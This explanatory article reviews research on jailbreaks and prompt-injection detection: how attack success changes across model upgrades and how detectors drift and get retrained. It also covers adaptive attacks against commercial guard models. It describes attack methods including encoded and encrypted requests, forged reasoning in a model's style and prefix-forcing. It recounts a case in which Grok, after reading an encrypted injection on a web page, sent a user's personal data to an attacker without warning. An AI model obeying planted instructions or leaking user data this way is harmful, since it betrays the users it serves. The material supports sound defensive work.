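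*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found clearer trends in how often 72 models broke safety rules when controlling a robot carer. Newer models did so less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violations, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one. Among 46 open models of known size, larger ones also broke the rules less often, with a weaker correlation of −0.36. The test had no attacker searching for a way through, so it is closer to the "plain question" column for Qwen than to the attack columns. Newer models are probably safer on average when nobody is trying to trick them.

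### Current models

The most recent comparison is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a red-team study of Anthropic's models. Franco tried TAP and a single persuasive message on 7,826 harmful requests per model. Across both attacks, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then tripled to 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

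A panel of five models from different companies judged the replies, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four of them agreed. The same panel judged all three targets, so a change of judge can't explain the differences between their results. This mattered because GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the suspected jailbreaks as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% as harmful. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's higher rate could come from a better attacker.

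Fable 5 did well against TAP partly because it often didn't reply. It replied to only 56.1% of TAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. The persuasive message's success rate still differed sharply between them, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

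The weak spots also changed between models. Opus 4.8 did worst on requests that endanger children, where the two attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% on Fable 5.1. It also complied with some technical requests, such as those about ransomware, that hardly ever worked on either Fable model. On Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. An operator who retested only Opus 4.8's known weaknesses would have thought Fable 5.1 much safer than it was.

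### Jailbreaks that outlive an upgrade

Many old attacks lose most of their power against new models, but some still work, even across models from different developers. AIM, a handwritten prompt from the JailbreakChat website, had an average success rate of 15% in PandaGuard in 2025, second only to an automated random search, at 24%. PandaGuard counts only top-scoring replies as successes, so lenient scoring can't explain this result. Success rates varied widely between models, and GPT and Claude models were generally much more resistant.

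*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack that was tested on leading models in May 2026. After the attack was disclosed and developers had updated their models, it was much less effective against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models, but still partly worked.

Two of the older attacks in the same test rely on very long prompts, which OpenAI's filters blocked before they reached GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unknown whether the model itself would have resisted them. A developer can change a filter without changing the model, so an apparent improvement in a new model may come from the filter.

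For detection, the survival of attacks such as AIM makes an upgrade a poor reason to delete old rules.

### Changing models

An operator who changes models can't rely on safety results for the old one, even if the new model comes from the same developer and has a higher version number. The operator has to rerun the tests on the exact version the application will use, with its filters in place.

To make the results comparable, the operator should use the same questions and the same version of the judge model. If that version is no longer available, the new judge should also score the old model's saved replies. The attacks should include stored texts and new ones generated against the new model. The stored texts show which known attacks still work, and the new ones give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. Each attack needs several runs, because even an attack with a high success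 rate may not reproduce consistently, as Xu, Hu and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2026). If the model also serves as a detector, the operator needs to measure its false positive and false negative rates again after an upgrade. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, for example, was better at refusing than the version before it but worse at classifying.

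## Encoded and disguised text that newer models can read

A more capable model can understand requests that its predecessor could not, including harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how this leads to new jailbreaks, and proposes two causes for the failure of safety training more generally: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a request that makes these objectives compete. For example, the user can tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. This instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of test requests that included such an instruction, compared with 6% when the opening was a plain greeting.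 The DAN prompts exploit the same conflict with long instructions for playing a character.

Mismatched generalisation means that a model's safety training doesn't cover all of its abilities. A model first learns from a wide variety of text, which may include obscure codes and rare languages. Its safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. The model may therefore be able to follow an encoded harmful request without having learned to refuse it.

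Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will solve neither problem. The conflict between objectives comes from how developers train models, whatever their size. Mismatched generalisation can get worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

### Encoded requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming and tried about 30 attacks on three models. One attack encoded both the request and the reply in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They labelled every reply by hand, marking it "unclear" if the model neither refused nor gave a harmful answer to the question, often because it hadn't understood.

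| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 rarely refused the encoded requests, but it seemed safe because it couldn't read them. It also failed on a harmless encoded question. GPT-4 could read the encoded requests and answered 11 of the 32, about a third. When the same requests were in plain English, each model gave a harmful answer to only one. GPT-4's safety training therefore worked much better on ordinary text, though the sample was small.

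The attack needed a model that could write Base64 as well as read it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests when only the request was in Base64, and to 6% when only the reply was.

GPT-3.5 was not safer overall. The role-play prompt AIM worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude. An operator who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would therefore have become less vulnerable to AIM but more vulnerable to encoded text. For every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model.

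GPT-4 still struggled with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and 62% of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues predicted that later models might manage it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that the general trend has continued. The researchers wrapped harmless biology questions in 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and measured how many questions Claude models still got right. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Transcripts showed that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Because the questions were harmless, the results show how well the models understood disguised text, not how often they would refuse it.

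*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) looked at harmful requests and found that an attack using invented codes worked better on more capable models.

Developers can extend safety training to particular codes, which may be why later versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude resisted most ready-made disguises. Combinations are harder to cover because there are so many. The strongest attack on GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' tests combined Base64 with several other techniques and succeeded on 94% of requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) pursues the same idea that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together.

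### Encrypted instructions in August 2026

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026) reports attacks on xAI's assistant Grok and Google's Gemini that used encryption, and contrasts them with attacks that use simple codes. Base64 only changes how text is written, and a capable model can read it unaided. Strong encryption makes text look random, and a model can't undo it just by predicting the next token. But developers had given both assistants a tool for running code, and the assistants used it to decrypt the attacker's instructions. The attacks therefore depended on that tool as well as on the model's own ability.

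The attack on Grok was an indirect prompt injection. The encrypted text was on a web page, and a user only had to ask for a summary of that page. Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation, without warning the user or asking for confirmation. The attack on Gemini was a jailbreak, in which the user supplied the encrypted text and got content that Gemini normally refuses to write.

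A static text scanner examines the input as it arrives, while the instructions are still encrypted. A list has no suspicious phrases to match, and a similarity search or classifier has no readable meaning to work with. The key was on the page too, but a scanner that only classifies text doesn't use it to decrypt the instructions. They became readable only after passing the scanner, in the output of code the assistant had just run. Adversa AI thinks that appearing as code output made the model trust them more than it would trust a web page.

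Adversa AI, which sells software to stop such attacks, published demonstrations without success rates. It told xAI about the attack on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data. The attack on Gemini became much less successful over the summer. As with GPT-3.5 in 2023, outsiders can't tell whether the developer changed the model, a filter or both.

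### Text that imitates the model's reasoning

Attackers can also leave their text readable and disguise who wrote it. Willison's point that models infer who is speaking partly from writing style comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which studied models that write out private reasoning before they answer. These models have learned to rely on their reasoning, so text they mistake for it can strongly influence them.

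The researchers had another language model write false reasoning in the target's style, concluding that a harmful request was acceptable. They added this to the user's message and tested 313 requests on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the false reasoning, they succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, and 17% to 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, with success rates of 60% and 63%.

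Rewriting the same arguments in ordinary prose cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing just the phrase "The user", which is common in that model's reasoning, reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues trained probes to recognise the effect, inside a model, of the markers that show who is speaking. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed behind each marker, so that only the marker differed. They then placed real users' messages behind the marker for tool output, such as a web page. In four open models, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that this was user text, so the markers had much less effect than the way the text was written.

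The same confusion helps explain ordinary prompt injection. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers varied the words around a fixed command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as coming from the user, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly.

A new version trained on a different format may therefore respond to different disguises. Ye and colleagues didn't compare versions before and after a change of format, but one of their findings supports this inference. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so its first word has no space in front of it. The model handles "The" with and without a leading space as two different tokens, and only the one without a space, which matches the format, made text register strongly as reasoning.

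However, the attack also worked unchanged on three models from other developers, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2, with success rates from 74% to 92%. The researchers noticed that several model families reason in similar styles. If a new version keeps the old style, changing the format might make little difference.

By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted the attack. These models seemed to have learned not to rely on text that resembled their own reasoning, but not to have become better at recognising where it came from. If so, upgrades have stopped one kind of imitation without fixing the underlying weakness.

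Willison described a related attack in August 2026 that combined encryption with false reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give developers their models' private reasoning in encrypted blocks, and researchers found they could pass a block from one model to another. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that reached them this way. A developer's own detector couldn't have read those blocks. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the problem to the companies.

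### A blind spot that can grow

A detector that can't decode a request has to judge it by appearance. Suppose a small detector misses every harmful request written in Base64. By Wei and colleagues' figures, about 3% of those requests would get a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 and 34% from GPT-4. The detector's false negative rate is the same for both models, but more attacks succeed against GPT-4 because it can read the requests the detector misses. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

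A newer detector can be worse than its predecessor at recognizing encoded attacks. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open detectors on 4,000 prompts for each kind of attack. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 and the larger version of its successor, Prompt Guard 2, both gave ordinary jailbreaks an average score of 0.98, where 1 means definitely an attack. For encoded attacks, Prompt Guard 1 averaged 1.00 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 averaged 0.02.

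The older detector may not have understood the encoded text any better. Its best cut-off on a standard benchmark was 0.9999, which suggests that it also gave very high scores to many harmless prompts. Meta may have reduced false positives in the newer detector but caused it to miss more disguised attacks.

A detector may be able to decode a disguised text, but not quickly enough to check every message without keeping users waiting. Fairoze and colleagues designed two types of attack that take many steps to decode. These got answers to all 12 harmful requests on the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok chat services of the time, and to 11 of 12 on Mistral's. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, recognised such attacks when used as a detector, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.96 for the two types. But it took an average of 3.5 seconds per prompt, while every purpose-built classifier took less than 0.3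 seconds.

Filtering also has a mathematical limit, which Ball and colleagues proved and Fairoze and colleagues summarise. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set number of computing steps to solve, one after another. An attacker can hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and make the whole prompt look innocent. If these puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, for some models a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell these prompts from harmless ones.

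The proof uses a model specially built to solve the puzzles, so it rules out a guarantee that fast filters work for every model, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Real attacks use simpler codes, and a fast detector can learn to recognise a particular code.

Zhu and colleagues combined their 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests and tested them against Anthropic's detectors, called Constitutional Classifiers. The detectors blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. One complex cipher got past them 52% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, but it reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Such ciphers will probably reduce accuracy less as models improve.

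An operator can look for this blind spot without any attack texts by giving the new model harmless questions in a range of codes. If the model can read a code that the detector can't, an attacker might be able to use that code to get past the detector.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The remedy that takes the least computing power is to decode text before scanning it. Software can decode Base64 almost instantly and pass the result to the detector. But attackers can always invent new codes, and blocking everything that looks encoded would also block harmless text from programmers and people solving puzzles. The operator could instead decode the text with a model as capable as the protected one, though each check might then take as much computing power as an answer.

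Encrypted instructions become readable once the assistant has run the code that decrypts them, so the operator can scan the output before the model acts on it. Adversa AI says its software stopped the attack on a coding agent at this stage. The operator has to scan every tool result as well as every message, which adds delay and more chances for false alarms.

A detector can also check the model's output, which is often in plain language even when the request was not. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted Fairoze and colleagues' attacks, often by producing harmful text and then removing it, which suggests that their developers check outputs. With this method, the operator pays to generate answers that are then blocked, and must either delay each reply or risk showing part of a harmful one. Attackers can also ask for an encoded reply, and in the Gemini attack the answer was encrypted.

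An agent may do harm through an action rather than its reply. Grok leaked data by opening a web address, so checking its written summary would have been too late. Adversa AI recommends asking for confirmation before an agent contacts a new address, and watching for suspicious sequences, such as reading an untrusted page, running code and then connecting to an unfamiliar site. Neither measure requires decoding the attack, but frequent confirmation requests make an agent less useful.

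Finally, a probe can measure the protected model's internal activity. To act on an encoded request, the model has to work out its meaning, which may be detectable in that activity even if the input and output are both encoded. Ye and colleagues showed that internal activity can predict whether attacks that imitate reasoning succeed. Across 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group where the inserted text registered least as the model's reasoning and 90% in the group where it registered most.

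They suggest flagging text whose apparent role differs from its real one, but they haven't tested this as a detector or measured its false positive rate. Users often paste old chatbot conversations into their messages, which could well set off false alarms. A probe draws on the protected model's own ability to read, so it may be worth retraining after every upgrade.

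## A jailbreak detector tested over ten months of new attacks

A detector can miss an attack it is able to interpret if the attack no longer resembles the examples the detector was trained on. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Julien Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, measures how quickly this happens. The researchers trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. They then tried two ways of keeping the detector up to date with new attacks.

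They think a separate detector is worth maintaining because a company can retrain it every week. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

### Dated attacks

To measure how well a detector works as new attacks appear, researchers need attacks with dates. Chatbot companies have them but keep users' messages private, so Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from public sources. The prompts cover late February to December 2023.

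The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. The researchers gave each prompt to a language model, read the 1,200 that produced a toxic reply, and found 54 hidden jailbreaks among them. Another 900 jailbreaks come from the collection that Shen and colleagues assembled for their study of DAN. Piet and colleagues wanted only universal jailbreaks, and many of those prompts were long role-plays that served a single purpose, so they kept only about a third.

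The remaining 3,000 jailbreaks are a simulation based on votes from the JailbreakChat website. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the site's data, showing the net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for 76 suitable jailbreaks. The researchers estimated the votes for the days between snapshots. They let each jailbreak enter the data on the day its net votes peaked, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an equal chance of representing a novice, who picks something well known, or an experienced user, who picks something that is gaining votes:

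novice's chance of picking a jailbreak = its net votes ÷ net votes of all jailbreaks

experienced user's chance = its current rate of gain in votes ÷ the total rate for all jailbreaks that are gaining votes

Finally, they added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising a few common requests.

This simulated mix probably changes more slowly than real use did. A jailbreak that OpenAI had already stopped would keep most of its votes unless people returned to withdraw them, so the imaginary novices would go on choosing it.

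### Nine months without retraining

The researchers built the detector by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to classify prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month, with an average of 4.2% over the whole test. With a looser threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it missed 2.0% on average and 2.5% in the last month.

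Piet and colleagues repeated the whole-period test ten times with different random seeds and report a margin of two percentage points either side of the average. They ran the last-month comparison only once. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is too large for that margin to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

The ageing detector still did better than a general-purpose one. Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%.

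### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label each week's prompts for retraining would be expensive, so Piet and colleagues let the detector do it instead:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a classifier on them.
2. That classifier labels every prompt from the following week.
3. The researchers treat its labels as correct and add the prompts to the training data.
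4. They train a new classifier on everything collected so far and use it for the next week.

The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that each version missed.

| Training | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling worked as well as human labelling because the jailbreaks changed gradually. When a new jailbreak reused much of earlier ones, the current classifier could still recognise it, though with less confidence. After training on it, the next classifier was better at detecting the next variation.

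Repetition must have helped too, because most of the jailbreaks in the data are drawn repeatedly from the same 76 texts, with different requests attached. Once the classifier had labelled a few copies of a text correctly, later copies were easy. This is fairly realistic, since people do reuse popular jailbreaks, but the average miss rate is a poor measure of how the detector handles a jailbreak on its first day.

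### When self-labelling fails

If the classifier labels a new attack as harmless, it enters the training data as an example of harmless text. The next classifier is then more likely to miss the same attack, and the error can continue each time the classifier is retrained.

The first classifier is therefore very important. When Piet and colleagues trained it on one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the version retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.0% for the same classifier without retraining. The self-labelled version could also no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

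Starting from that single week, the detector missed more jailbreaks when it was retrained less often. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining, and 4.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. With human labels, the miss rate stayed between 0.2% and 0.4% throughout. Monthly retraining did work when the first classifier was trained on a full month of labelled data.

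Two attempts to save computing power also made the detector miss more jailbreaks. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the classifier was least sure about, which seemed the most informative, raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, missed 5.4% when trained on its own labels and 0.3% when trained on human ones.

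Self-labelling is least useful against a completely new kind of attack. GCG and AutoDAN are automated methods that generate text to add to a harmful request, and the training data contained no examples of either. The detector that was retrained weekly caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If these attacks had arrived in its normal traffic, it would have labelled most of them harmless and added them to its training data.

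### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues built a second system, called active monitoring, to detect unfamiliar attacks. It tests whether a suspected jailbreak also works with other requests, instead of examining the prompt's wording.

The system first checks the model's reply to the user with OpenAI's moderation service, which labels harmful text, and stops if the service finds nothing harmful. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, which it did correctly in 95% of test cases. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral 7B, a small open model. The moderation service labels the replies, and the system reports a jailbreak if they contain at least five kinds of harm.

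The score counts kinds of harm rather than harmful replies because some prompts produce harmful text no matter what request they contain. A long violent story, for example, may lead the model to ignore the new request and continue the story. All ten replies would be harmful in the same way, so the prompt would score only one.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply. The paper's introduction gives the detection rate as 4.1% in one place, but the tables show that this is the miss rate. The system caught 81.5% of all attempted jailbreaks, including those that failed.

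That is worse than the retrained detector's 0.2% miss rate at the same false positive rate, but active monitoring did much better on the unfamiliar attacks. Among prompts that produced harmful replies, active monitoring caught 79% of GCG attacks and 51% of AutoDAN attacks, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

Using both systems together raised the detection rate only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new attacks to add to the detector's training data. Active monitoring is slow because it needs the model's reply and then ten more replies.

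Because the tests run on Mistral 7B, the system would probably miss encoded requests that only a stronger model can read. Sending the ten requests to the protected model instead would avoid this problem, and the results would reflect each upgrade to that model, but it would cost more.

### False alarms in a million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A false positive rate of 1% on the 999,000 harmless prompts produces 9,990 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% produces 999. The table applies Piet and colleagues' average detection rates to this example.

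| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 1% | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| First month only | 0.1% | 958 | 999 | 49% |
| Retrained weekly | 1% | 998 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Retrained weekly | 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |

The stricter threshold accounts for nearly all of the drop in false alarms. Retraining lets the operator use that threshold while missing three attacks instead of 42.

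In the study's data, about one prompt in six was a jailbreak. A false positive rate of 0.1% therefore means about 20 false alarms against nearly 3,900 correct ones, so almost all the prompts the detector labelled as attacks were attacks. It also means that the measured false positive rate depends on only about 20 prompts. In the example with a million prompts, a detector using the same threshold would add roughly one harmless prompt to its training data as an "attack" for every real one. Self-labelling could work much less well on real traffic than it did in the study.

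### What the test leaves out

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. Keeping up with new attacks may not help a detector resist attackers who respond to it, or vice versa. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that keeping up with gradual change and resisting deliberate evasion were largely separate problems, and that no earlier strategy had improved both over a three-year test.

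The jailbreaks were also all from 2023, and most were written by people. Piet and colleagues left out attacks that unfold over a conversation and all automated attacks except GCG and AutoDAN. They considered automated attacks less common because such attacks required money and expertise. That was reasonable for 2023, but capable models have since made attack writing much easier to automate.

The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts also came from different places, so a detector could score well by learning to recognise the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin trained probes on four models and scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training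 prompts, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The Berkeley detector may have been similarly helped by the harmful requests in its data, which came from the same pool throughout the ten months. But it can't have relied on those requests alone, because it missed about nine in ten of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which also contained openly harmful requests.

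The test also can't show how much model upgrades contributed to the detector's decline. Piet and colleagues treat the protected model as fixed. They suggest that jailbreaks changed because developers trained their models to resist the old ones, which fits the disappearance of DAN in late 2023. But they didn't check whether the detector missed more attacks after particular releases, such as the June and November versions of GPT-3.5. Changing fashions on the website could also have caused some of the drift.

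A model upgrade can break some detectors directly. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that even small updates to a model could make toxicity classifiers that use its embeddings fail without any obvious sign. It recommends retraining them after every update. The Berkeley detector avoids this problem because it uses the prompt itself as input and doesn't depend on the protected model.

### Updating a commercial detector in 2026

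Later studies have tested parts of the same idea on newer attacks. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor kept its detector up to date from April to June 2026. During that period, the company identified 15 new threats that the detector needed to learn, and an automated system dealt with 14 of them. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice.

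The process begins when staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every prompt that the current detector gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. It then trains a new detector on these and the data from earlier rounds. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand.

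The old detector caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. It caught 97% of role-play jailbreaks but also flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, so a new kind of attack can cause false alarms as well as misses. After retraining, it caught about 98% or more of both the harmful gambling requests and the role-play jailbreaks, with false positive rates below 2%.

Training the detector on one threat did little to help it catch the next. Its performance was measured by F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. On jailbreaks disguised in mathematical symbols, five rounds of training on other threats raised the score only from 58 to 69, while training on that kind of jailbreak raised it to 97. The old detector did better in general than these scores suggest, because the company chose threats that had already got past it.

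Ming and colleagues also found that training only on difficult examples worked worse, as it had in the Berkeley study. The main difference is that in their system a person must confirm each new threat. They keep this step because it makes the training data harder for an attacker to corrupt.

### Noticing that an attack is new

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is meant to automate that first step by flagging prompts that look unlike its training data and then learning from them. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it never flagged two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary traffic.

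Another approach is to look for changes across a series of attacks. The method in Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compares each attack prompt with stored examples from every known attack method, using the protected model's internal activity. For each known method, it calculates

p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new prompt) ÷ (1 + number of stored examples)

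A small p means the prompt would be unusual for that method. The system combines the evidence from the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known method explains them well for three steps in a row. A lasting switch from one familiar attack to another should therefore not keep triggering the alarm.

This version detected 46% of unseen attack methods, and a version that used the whole history detected 65%. Adding either version to an existing detector raised the share of jailbreaks caught, among those that would otherwise have succeeded, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Like a probe, the method is specific to one model.

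### Dated prompt injections

Prompt injection changes over time too. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,552 distinct injections from pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and classified them by technique, position on the page and goal. The injections from 2025 covered 481 combinations of these three, and another 133 appeared in 2026. Injections that try to give the model a new role rose from 21.4% of the total in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

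The real variety may well be greater, because the researchers found candidate pages with an existing classifier and 25 text patterns, which would tend to miss unfamiliar injections. Someone could use the dates to train a detector on the earlier injections and test it on the later ones, as Piet and colleagues did with jailbreaks, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing this.

There is evidence that prompt injection detectors struggle with unfamiliar attacks, though it comes from holding out types of attack rather than attacks from later dates. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random split of its data, but 75.5% when three attack types were kept out of its training. The random test was easy partly because 70.1% of its prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites related work in which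 several commercial detectors failed on indirect injections.

False alarms are a larger problem on web pages, which are full of legitimate instructions such as button labels and help text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the general-purpose models at detecting injections, but it flagged about 14% of clean pages in HTML, the code that browsers read. At that rate, a million pages, 1,000 of them containing injections, would produce more than 140,000 false alarms. A much smaller detector that the researchers trained on similar pages flagged 1.35% of clean pages, which would produce about 13,500 false alarms in the same million pages.

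## Four commercial and open detectors against attackers who adapt

The detector that Piet and colleagues followed through 2023 became less accurate even though nobody was trying to get past it. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, is a harder test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied that test to 12 published defences. They got past all 12, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

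Three of the 12 defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, and two check whether a text has changed a model's behaviour. The other four are detectors that a company can place in front of an existing application.

### The detectors and the results

PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are open models that anyone can download. Each is a small classifier based on BERT, a type of language model that analyses text but doesn't write it. Their developers trained them on harmless prompts mixed with known jailbreaks and injections. The two versions of PromptGuard 2 have 86 million and 22 million parameters, so they add little cost or delay. Model Armor is a commercial service from Google, which keeps the design private.

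Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, such as managing email and calendars, in which an attacker can plant text in what the agent reads. They used 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attackers could revise their wording after seeing the detector's response. An attack succeeded in a scenario if any of up to 800 tries worked.

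The table compares these results with AgentDojo's own static attack, a single ready-made template. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Detector | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
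| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the detectors lowered the adaptive success rate by only 6 to 10 percentage points. Switching to GPT-5 Mini with no detector lowered it by 25 points. PIGuard did best on both models, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by almost half. PromptGuard had little effect on either the agent's work or the attacks.

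Protect AI's detector sometimes mistook the information attackers wanted to steal for an attack and removed it. Nasr and colleagues left out the goals this affected, so the detector's 81% on GPT-5 Mini covers a different set of scenarios and doesn't mean that it helped the attackers.

### False alarms

The drop in completed tasks suggests that some detectors often flag harmless text, and other tests have measured this directly. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced both the detector now called PIGuard and NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The PromptGuard and Protect AI detectors of the time classified fewer than 60% of these prompts correctly, while guessing would get 50%.

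*Confidently Wrong* repeated the test in 2026, after setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection. Protect AI's detector flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts and 40% of harmless emails and tables. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 flagged 19% of the NotInject prompts, and the smaller version flagged 13%.

At the same thresholds, Protect AI's detector and the larger PromptGuard 2 each missed 69% of the instructions inserted into those documents to take over the model's task, and the smaller PromptGuard 2 missed 97%. Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.42, so it tended to rate clean documents as more suspicious than injected ones, which no choice of threshold can fix.

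The detectors also missed attacks that worked. About two in five of the injections in the wider test worked on two small Qwen models, and Protect AI's detector and the larger PromptGuard 2 missed between 53% and 68% of those.

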